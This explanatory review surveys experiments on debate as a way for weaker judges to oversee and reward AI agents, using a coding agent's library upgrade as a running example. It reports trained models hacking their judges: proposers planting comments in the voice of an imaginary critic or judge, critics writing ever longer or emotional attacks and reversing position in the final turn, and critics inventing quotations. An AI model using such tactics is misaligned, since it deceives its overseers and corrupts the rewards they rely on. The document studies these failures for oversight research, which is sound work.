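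Finally, the training was not myopic, because the agent maximized the discounted sum of its rewards over the whole stay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a debate won 12 steps later still counted for about 89% as much as one won immediately. A dose could therefore earn credit for bringing the patient into a state where later doses were easy to justify, even at λ = 1, where the medical reward disappears. This leaves room for the multi-step reward hacking that MONA is designed to prevent. The study therefore tests debate as a source of step rewards, but not combined with myopic optimization.

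There appears to be no direct follow-up with a language-model agent. Later experiments, including *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and the work of Elasky and colleagues, reward or judge complete answers rather than sequences of actions. In one respect, though, they are a better guide to the library upgrade than the sepsis study is. The sepsis debaters helped largely because they could see 38 features that the judge couldn't, whereas Elasky and colleagues let the judge read everything the critic could. A reviewer of the upgrade can likewise read all of the company's code.

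## Does debate make verdicts on a single proposal more accurate?

A step reward can only be as good as the verdict it is based on. Researchers can measure how accurate verdicts are without training any models. They show the judge proposals whose correctness they already know and count how often it labels them correctly with and without a debate.

Nearly all the proposals in these experiments are complete answers or programs, not steps taken by an agent. A program resembles the library upgrade in that the judge can read every line, the flaw may appear only with an unusual input, and a critic can name that input. But anyone can run a program to see whether it passes its tests, while the upgrade's merit depends on what happens over the coming quarter. The results are fair evidence on whether a critic helps a weak judge notice a flaw in something it can read, but much weaker evidence on whether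 debate improves forecasts.

### One proposer, one critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They used the design described earlier, in which a proposer solves a problem and a critic is free to agree. The critic is another instance of the proposer's model, and the judge is a weaker model from the same family. In a full debate, the proposer and the critic exchange rebuttals after the critic's opening. The judge sees the whole problem and solution but doesn't run code.

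The problems were nearly 1,000 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. A program was correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution was correct if every cell matched the target grid.

Between 60% and 74% of the solutions were right, depending on the model, so a judge who accepted everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called *macro-F1*. For each label, precision *P* is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the solutions deserving the label that receive it. The two combine into

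$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the F₁ scores for "right" and "wrong". If 75% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because its score for "wrong" is zero.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 83.3% |
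| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9% | 76.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1% | 61.5% | 76.1% | 77.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 73.9% |

In the top three pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. In the other two it made no detectable difference, and the data rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points. The puzzle results are imprecise because there were few puzzles, and plausible gains range from 6 to 26 points.

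The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally prompted the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to do its own check. When they removed those instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the consultancy score rose and debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 7.3. They consider 7.3 the more robust estimate.

A reader of their blog post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who uses both labels equally often, even one who is guessing. They replied that debate had also raised plain accuracy, by 7.6 points in the larger Qwen pairing and by about 11 in each of the puzzle pairings. The choice of measure therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

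Most of debate's gain over consultancy came from rejecting wrong solutions. The drop of 7.3 to 10 points in wrong acceptances, mentioned earlier, is measured as a share of all verdicts. Only about a quarter of the programs in the larger Qwen pairing were wrong, so the drop there is much larger as a share of wrong programs. The judge accepted roughly 61% of them after a consultancy and 33% after a debate, and it accepted about 95% of the right programs in both cases. If acceptance earned a reward of 1 and rejection earned 0, debate would widen the gap in average reward between right and wrong programs from 0.34 to 0.62, although a third of the wrong programs would still earn the full reward.

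### When a critic helps

After comparing the five pairings, Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only if the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

In one task, for example, a program had to decide whether a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total size could exist, and it answered yes for totals that were too small. When the judge saw only the solution, it traced the program through the examples in the problem statement and accepted it. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is larger than the program assumed. The judge then made up a small test case, saw the program fail and rejected it. The warning about the quarterly report should help in the same way, because the judge learns where to look.

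The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar warning. The critic said a program would fail on the input 0, and it did, printing 4 instead of 1. But the judge claimed the code had a special case for 0, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had another model review samples of the judges' correct verdicts. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge had done its own checking in 78% to 100% of the sampled verdicts. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking for itself.

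These conditions are a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairings can't establish them. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the data can't show whether one would be enough. No human checked the model's reviews of the judges. The blog post's account of the same experiments is also less favorable. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong, and the post suggests that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping". That gap isn't conclusive either, because critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway. If the judge does mostly follow the critic, the critic's mistakes will directly affect the agent's reward.

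A critic helps a stronger judge less. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that played the debaters. The consultancy score rose from 69.2% to 80.5% while the debate score barely moved, so the advantage of debate shrank to 3.3 points. When they also used the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The critic had helped the small judge do about as well as the large one. This help is useful when a supervisor is weaker than its agent, but a company that already trusts a judge as capable as its agent would gain little from it.

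Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic against the judge on a small labelled sample before using debate to assign rewards. For library upgrades, a company could use old upgrades whose consequences it already knows. The sample would have to include some that went wrong long after the tests passed, because those cases matter most.

### Should the proposer answer the critic?

In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one. In the larger Qwen pairing, stopping after the critic's opening used about 31,000 tokens per problem, compared with 38,000 for consultancy and 60,000 for a full debate.

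The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, did respond to rebuttals, but its overall accuracy barely changed. After reading them, it changed 104 rejections to acceptances and only 28 acceptances to rejections. Wrong rejections fell from 11.4% of verdicts to 7.5%, while wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. Both sides wrote rebuttals, so this isn't a clean test of self-defence, but the result is consistent with the proposer's replies being persuasive whether or not the solution was right.

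The results on the Opus puzzles help explain why the proposer's defence added so little. When the judge saw only the solution, 21% of its verdicts were rejections of right answers, since it often couldn't work out the rule itself. Letting the proposer explain and defend its answer reduced this to 2.5% but raised wrong acceptances from 16% to 27.7%. Adding the critic's opening instead cut wrong rejections to 0.8%, with wrong acceptances at 19.2%. A critic that is free to agree can confirm that an answer is right, which is most of what the judge needed from the proposer, and is less likely than the proposer to endorse a wrong answer.

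The coding agent's defence of its own upgrade adds almost nothing to accuracy, so designers lose little by removing it, which strengthens the case against allowing it. This result doesn't extend to designs where the critic must object, because a good upgrade would then need a proponent to argue for it.

Critics also invent objections. On the programming tasks, they disagreed with a correct solution in 3% to 10.7% of all cases, often after tracing the code incorrectly. In one debate, the proposer pointed out the line that the critic had skipped, and the critic repeated the same faulty trace. In the larger Qwen pairing, wrong rejections were 3.4% of verdicts with or without rebuttals, even though a reply should help most when the objection is invented.

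### A defender who did not write the proposal

A third party can also make the case for a proposal. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this on chatbots' replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful content out of a model. The judge had to decide whether each reply was unsafe. That is close to accepting or rejecting a single action, since the judge is deciding whether something a model did was acceptable.

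A critic looks for safety violations in a reply, a defender offers innocent interpretations or missing context, and a judge then scores the reply. One small model, Qwen3-14B, plays all three roles. The reply came from another system, so the defender is not defending its own output. The debate can end early if the critic and the defender agree about the risk.

Lin and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on a set of 11,100 replies. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

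$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which the judge and the humans agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Rounds of debate | Kappa | Cost compared with no debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 3.3 |
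| 4 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 3.8 |

One round provides about three quarters of the total gain, and the score falls slightly after three rounds. This matches the finding that later speeches add little. These results don't show that a defender is useful, because Lin and colleagues never tested the critic without the defender. The critic alone might have produced most of the improvement, or it might have made the judge reject too many harmless replies.

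The judge and the debaters in the experiment were also equally strong. The gain came from having one model examine a reply from two directions, which could help any judge that tends to overlook things. A single call to the larger model GPT-4o reached 0.759, better than any of the debates, but cost a little over twice as much as the three-round version. For a company with access to a stronger trusted judge, the advantage of debate here was its lower cost.

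### How large a gap can the judge handle?

Verdicts may change as the debaters become more capable relative to the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of widely varying ability debate and judge 20 questions from each of four sets. They assigned the sides and ran each debate for three rounds. They gave each model separate *Elo ratings* for debating and judging. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games out of 11.

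Models with greater general capability were better judges on three of the four question sets, but they were not clearly harder to judge as debaters on any of the four. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because debaters work against each other. A stronger model makes a better case for the wrong answer, but its opponent also makes a better case for the right one.

That is encouraging, but Engels and colleagues also extrapolate from the fitted ratings to estimate that oversight would succeed only 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 points above the judge in general ability. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The other three oversight games in the paper had success rates of 9.4% to 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games, so the higher number for debate doesn't mean it is the better method. The estimate is based on few questions and on models that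 are now old, and the paper does not report the judges' accuracy without a debate.

Their work measures how often the judge is right, while Elasky and colleagues measure how much the critic adds. Both findings could hold for the same judge, because a critic needs some advantage over the judge to be useful, but a judge much weaker than the critic can't make use of that advantage. Neither study tested this explanation directly, although the poor results with Qwen3-4B would be consistent with it.

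More recent tests with capable judges are also mixed. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten little-known technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements they were assigned, and they had no text that was hidden from the judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although a change that large could be due to chance. Both judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from the debates, and in every debate a capable model argued for a false statement. A later section covers the human judges, who did better.

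### Why hidden text made debate look stronger

Debate's early successes came mostly from reading tests in which the judge couldn't see the text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges were right 48% of the time unaided, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed which quotes were real, so a debate gave the judge reliable facts it couldn't otherwise get. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then tested *double consultancy*, where the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side sees the other's. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, which suggests that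 much of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers rather than from the debaters refuting each other. When Kenton and colleagues moved to mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but weaker judges did about as well, or nearly as well, by answering alone. On such questions, the debaters can contribute only reasoning, which the judge has to be able to follow.

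The library upgrade falls between the two kinds of test. The judge could read the reporting service's code, but in a large company nobody will read all of it before approving one change. A critic who quotes the line that checks for negative totals supplies a fact the judge could have found but didn't have. If the judge can confirm that the line exists, the hidden-text results are relevant to that part of the argument. They are less relevant to the next part, where the judge must work out what the line will do under the new version.

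### When the standard itself is unclear

All these measurements need an agreed right answer, and an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako gave misleading results without one. They ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the judge appeared to accept 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw the solution alone. They traced this to the tasks and their tests rather than to debate. In one task, the instructions asked for a series covering a range of dates with both ends included, which is ten days for January 1 to 10, but the test passed only programs that returned nine. The debaters wrote sensible programs, which the judge accepted but the test marked wrong. A review by AI models later found problems in 646 of the tasks.

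Agents will often act under instructions that are at least as vague. Suppose the company told the coding agent to upgrade the library "without breaking anything". The proponent could argue that the reporting service relied on behaviour the library never guaranteed, so the fault lies with the service. The critic could argue that crashing a quarterly report clearly counts as breaking something. Both would be describing the code accurately, and a more capable judge wouldn't settle the dispute. The company has to decide beforehand whether the instruction covers every service that depends on the old behaviour, and tell the judge what it decided.

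## What happens when a proposer is trained to win the verdict

Training gives debaters practice at winning over their judge, which the debaters in those measurements did not have. When the verdict is the reward, an agent learns to propose more of whatever the judge accepts, so a judge who did well on its early proposals may do badly on later ones. Several experiments from 2026 measured this effect on problems with known answers, so the researchers could compare what the judge rewarded with what was correct.

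### A proposer alone with the judge

The most extensive experiment is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The proposer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to solve competition mathematics problems, and a weaker, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own, slightly more than the proposer did at first, but the proposer soon overtook it.

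With no critic, the proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The verdicts got worse too. The researchers tracked them with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepted and rejected, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepted and rejected. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It fell steadily during training.

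The proposer learned to win verdicts by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which is called judge hacking. It used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It also added comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic who wasn't there, and about 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

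One published transcript concerns a puzzle about nine numbered letters. A boss puts them on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, since the secretary might have typed letter 9 already or might receive it later in the afternoon. The model's solution also described an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the argument easy to follow. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

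Tricks like this also carry over easily to new problems. When the reward came from the judge, the gap between reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller than when it was based on true answers. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If a coding agent found wording that got a library upgrade approved, it could probably use that wording for a database change as well.

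In this experiment, each solution disappeared after its verdict, whereas a coding agent's work stays in the repository. If the agent wrote "reviewed, no service relies on negative totals" in a code comment to win today's verdict, the judge of its next change would read the comment too. MONA removes the reward for planting such text to influence later verdicts, but text that helps win the current verdict would still affect later ones.

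### A critic that trains too

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play the critic, with the opposite reward. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak as training continued. The judge's verdicts also held up for much longer. A proposer trained on the true answers peaked at 77.3%, so debate recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap.

The gain of two percentage points is small. It comes from four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one run on true answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty. The gain in stability matters more, because training for too long did much less harm with a critic than without one.

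In one transcript, the critic helped the judge catch an error. The proposer had minimized an expression by setting a quantity to what appeared to be its lowest value. The critic pointed out that an equation then has only one real root, while the problem requires three. The judge checked this, agreed and rejected the solution. In another transcript, the critic attacked a correct solution on a technicality, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

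The researchers also told the proposer to write convincing wrong answers. Training on verdicts overrode this instruction, with or without a critic, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This is only mildly reassuring, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a goal the model acquired in training.

### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, members of the team report that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit on the length of critiques. The critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer objections, which impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, although the critic still used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge rule against the solution. The researchers think debate training will probably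 lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters. But a word limit also restrains honest critics, who could explain the problem with the quarterly report in 150 words but perhaps not a flaw that involves five services.

Wells and colleagues saw even more of this behaviour in an experiment that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent work. A Qwen3-30B-A3B model played both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged. In the two-turn version, the judge decided after the critic answered the proposal. The four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

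Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate ended with more accurate proposals than consultancy, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. In the four-turn version, however, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal as inadequate, in strong, emotional language. It had also learned to call a proposal correct in its first speech and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer.

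The ranking of the methods is only suggestive, because it comes from a single random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The critic's behaviour is better established, because it also appeared, though more slowly, when a copy of the Qwen model was the judge.

### Why proposals can improve while verdicts get worse

Training uses only the differences between rewards. For each problem, Wells and colleagues ran eight debates and subtracted the proposer's average reward from its reward in each one. If a harsh critic lowers every reward by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the effect. In this invented example, four of the eight proposals are correct:

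| | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Average reward | Correct proposals' reward above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After the critic turns harsh | 20% | 5% | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| If the judge rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the signal is a quarter as strong as before but still favours correct proposals. Learning stops only when the judge treats correct and wrong proposals alike. Training would push the proposer towards wrong proposals if they survived the critic's attacks more often than correct ones.

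The same verdicts would be nearly useless for approving live actions. Suppose 80 out of 100 proposed upgrades are good. The judge in the second row would approve 16 good ones and one bad one, and block the other 64 good ones, some of which close security holes. If the agent could resubmit after a rejection, with an independent 5% chance of approval each time, a bad upgrade would have a 64% chance of being approved within 20 attempts. A company that wants to use debate both for training and for approving actions therefore has to check the verdicts themselves, because proposals can improve even when the verdicts are unsound.

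Harsh verdicts can also ruin training when one option has a fixed reward. Under the earlier scheme, acceptance earns 1, rejection earns −3 and asking a colleague earns 0. Proposing a good upgrade with a 20% chance of acceptance would earn −2.2 on average, so the agent would learn to ask a colleague every time. The mathematics experiments had no such option, and a rejection didn't affect the next problem. An agent, however, has to continue from wherever a rejection leaves it. If its training counted later rewards, it could also learn to steer toward situations where the critic's usual complaints don't work.

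### Does the critic have to be honest?

The blog post by the RLAIF researchers argues that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because after training the developers keep only the proposer's first response. The method has worked if the proposals improve, even if the critic argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts.

That makes sense for a critic that the developers discard, but in this experiment the critic and the proposer were the same model. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. A company that trained its coding agent this way would be training the model that writes its code to fabricate. The researchers didn't test whether the habit carries over outside the critic role. In a comment on *Suggestions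 for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 blog post, David Africa raised the related concern that training an aggressive debating persona could give a model other bad tendencies. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce this risk but double the memory needed.

An honest critic may also be hard to train. When the researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for giving its own verdict, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. So the obstacle was probably the judge, whose verdicts may have been too erratic or too hard to change for good arguments to earn a consistent reward.

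### The advantage of speaking last

The critic's change of position in the final speech worked because nobody could answer it. In the debate over the library upgrade, the critic could first say that the code looks fine and then end with "This upgrade will corrupt every invoice." The coding agent might know that this is false but have no turn left to say so. Even in a two-turn debate, the critic has an advantage, because it can fit its attack to a finished proposal, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

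*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* borrows two remedies from American school debating. The closing speeches may not introduce new arguments, and the side defending the proposition speaks last. The ban on new arguments would stop the false claim about invoices, but it would also exclude a true warning about the quarterly report if the critic only discovered the problem late in the debate. For an action that could cause lasting damage, that risk seems too great to justify the ban.

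Giving the proposer the last word has some experimental support. With the weakened judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adding a rebuttal after the critique kept the verdicts accurate for longer, and the proposals became nearly as accurate as those trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The proposer used the rebuttal partly to shout back in capitals, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The rebuttal had no benefit with the normal judge.

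Another remedy is to have both sides speak at the same time. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters this way, so that each saw only the speeches its opponent had made in earlier turns. In the comments on the blog post, Ethan Elasky pointed out that both sides could still save their best arguments for the final turn, and recommended combining simultaneous speeches with other rules. One rule would require every argument to appear in the first speech or respond directly to something new. Another, from Barnes and Christiano, lets a debater give up part of its reward for an extra round. The coding agent could then use an extra round to answer the claim about invoices, and a true late warning would still count. This second rule looks like the best option for judging an agent's actions because it excludes no information, although the judge would sometimes have to read a longer debate.

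None of the 2026 training experiments tested the payment rule. Elasky, a former competitive debater, also doubted that borrowing more from human debate formats would help much, because the most competitive formats have become games that outsiders hardly recognize. Another commenter warned that extra roles and rules make a debate harder to analyse and may weaken the benefits of training a model against itself.

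### Selecting winners instead of training them

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, tried a substitute in 2026 called *best-of-N*. It generates many outputs from an untrained model and keeps those that score best with the judge. The group applied this to both sides of a debate:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to one problem.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
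3. The judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
4. To imitate a trained critic, the procedure draws *m* critiques of a solution at random and keeps the one that lowers the judge's score most. The average score under this rule is the solution's value.
5. To imitate a trained proposer, it draws *n* solutions and keeps the one with the highest value.
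6. The final measure is the probability that this solution is correct.

With *N* solutions ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the chance that the procedure keeps the one ranked *k* is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

For *N* = 50 and *n* = 10, this is 18% for the best solution and 65% for the top five together. Raising *n* optimizes the proposer more strongly for the judge's approval, and raising *m* optimizes the critic more strongly against the proposer.

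An invented example with three critiques per upgrade shows why a stronger critic ought to help:

| | Judge's scores after the three critiques | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with the overflow problem | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Good upgrade | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.6 |

Only one critique of the bad upgrade mentions the quarterly report. The bad upgrade scores higher than the good one when the critic is average, but the good one wins easily when the critic is the strongest.

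Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters and a Qwen3.6-35B model judged. The group chose 28 questions that Sonnet usually failed: programming tasks, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Selecting programs by the judge's score alone raised their scores but lowered their accuracy. On the puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic counteracted the judge hacking on the programs and the Lean proofs. Optimizing the critic decides the outcome in the invented example, but it made no detectable difference on any of the three sets.

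This doesn't prove that a stronger critic is useless, because the method is too noisy to detect small gains. Optimizing the critic did help on five of the ten programming tasks, mostly by selecting critiques that contained a numerical counterexample. In one task, a program used a formula to predict the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a small network. The weaker critic tested several small cases and found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critic found a case where the formula gives 6 and claimed that the true value is 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, so the critic was right that the formula fails in this case but wrong about the correct answer. The verdict was still right, but a judge who accepts such a claim unchecked would also accept a false counterexample to a good program.

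A follow-up comment on the post suggests another explanation. Even the unoptimized critic's score was an average over many critiques, and this averaging accounted for most of the benefit. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on the programming tasks with rebuttals. If that holds more widely, a company might benefit more from collecting several ordinary critiques of an upgrade than from training one strong critic. But averaging works only if enough of the critiques mention the quarterly report.

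On the programs and puzzles, rebuttals improved accuracy more than extra thinking time for the proposer did. On the Lean proofs, they lowered accuracy while the proposer won more often, so they mainly made wrong proofs more convincing. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals changed almost nothing when the debaters had not been optimized. One plausible reason for the difference is that Arcadia Alignment's critic had to object to every solution, so a correct one needed a defence, while Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree. Another is that selection depends on small differences in score, so a rebuttal that raises the judge's confidence from 60% to 80% can change which solution is selected without changing any single verdict.

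Studies also disagree about whether the critic needs training, and this conflict is harder to settle. In preliminary runs, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that a frozen critic was no better than none, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's frozen critic did well, probably because best-of-N can select only from what an untrained model already writes, while a long training run can discover new ways past a critic that never adapts. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimizing the critic may begin to help once the proposer has learned to exploit the frozen one. The sepsis study supports this, since debaters who had trained without an opponent did badly against one. It is therefore safer to assume that an agent trained for a long time needs a critic that keeps learning.

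Best-of-N is also a poor model of a sequence of actions, because it treats each question independently. When an agent takes the action that scores best, it changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. If the coding agent picked the upgrade with the overflow problem, it would build further changes on top of it and would not reconsider the upgrade in later selections.

### Is the critic only keeping the proposer away from the judge's blind spots?

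A newer version of the 2018 pixel game suggests a modest answer to the question of what the critic contributes. Perfect players chose which 4 of an image's 36 squares the judge saw. The experimenters varied how hard the players optimized by using *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best fraction of the available moves instead of always taking the best one.

When a proposer without a critic optimized harder, the class it named was correct less often, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. With a critic, accuracy stayed roughly level. But debate was at most 2.9 points more accurate than averaging the judge's predictions over random squares. When the experimenters also trained the judge on the games, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy. The critic seems to have helped mainly by keeping the proposer away from the rare selections that fooled the judge.

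If so, a better-trained judge would leave less for the critic to do. The research plan in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* included training the judge together with the debaters. But the pixel judge learned from the true label of every image, and nobody has such labels for library upgrades whose problems appear months later. The players also couldn't explain anything, whereas a critic of the upgrade can explain how the library and the reporting service interact, which is more useful to a judge than a few extra pixels.

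### Training prover-estimator debate

The experiments so far used ordinary critics. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which an estimator gives a probability to each smaller claim in the prover's argument. The main models had 1 billion parameters, and the questions were about passages of several thousand words. A stronger model checked the last claim in place of the judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator at every iteration to match that model's labels, and they trained the prover at every fifth iteration.

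Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much in up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a trend, and the prover's reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence doesn't support their claim that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale". The runs with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed, but those models are still small, and the 8-billion run lasted only 120 iterations. Guan and Hou themselves list model size, computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes. They also say that the models settled into degenerate strategies that exploit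 the estimator, but the prover barely changed from its starting point, so it can hardly have learned a strategy. With one update every five iterations, it had only about 20 updates in 100 iterations.

The simplest explanation is that the models couldn't do the task. The estimator couldn't judge the claims even with the passage and correct-answer labels from a stronger model, which is more help than the theory assumes. A better test would first find models that can split an argument sensibly and estimate probabilities well, then measure whether training on the debate's payoffs improves or worsens these skills. Guan and Hou propose a similar order.

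They also never tested obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. Every claim in their debates was about a fixed passage, so a capable reader could settle it. The coding agent's claims would be about what 100 services will do next quarter, and each action it took would change some of the facts that the next debate had to estimate.

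## Tests with human judges and with agents that use tools

In most experiments so far, a model judged a finished answer. There is much less evidence about human judges or about judgments of an agent's next action. That evidence includes two chess games, an exercise with chess positions, an experiment on rhetoric and a benchmark of customer-service agents.

### A chess player with two dishonest advisers

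Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, reported a game in which a weak player chose every move on the advice of three stronger players, two of whom wanted the player to lose. It worked like this:

1. Someone outside the game secretly made one adviser honest and two dishonest.
2. After each move, the player sent the advisers a picture of the board.
3. The advisers recommended moves and argued about them in a group chat.
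4. The player chose a move, and a computer opponent replied within seconds.

Each move is a single action, the advisers are the debaters, and the player, Alex, is the judge. Alex was rated roughly 800 to 900, the advisers 1500 to 1600, and the computer perhaps 1200 to 1300. Playing alone against a computer rated about 400 points higher, Alex could expect to win only about one game in eleven.

Alex won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. Alex had focused on judging moves instead of people, and had found it much easier to compare the recommended moves than to think of good ones. Alex took agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, and otherwise avoided positions that looked risky.

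The other liar did worse. He recommended a king move that everyone else thought was bad, and stuck to it. He later explained that backing down would have looked suspicious, since an honest adviser wouldn't change his mind just because two probable liars disagreed with him. Alex trusted the first liar, and almost all of that liar's advice was good. He was planning to betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that he never had the chance to do it.

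At one point the honest adviser recommended a queen move, and the liar, whom Alex trusted, made up a worry that the queen would get trapped. Alex played something safer. A chess engine later showed that the worry was correct and that the honest adviser's move could have lost the game. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a pawn push that would have won easily, but Alex rejected it because it looked like a trap. So a judge can be right about a move while being wrong about who is honest, and an honest debater can lose an argument because a good action looks bad.

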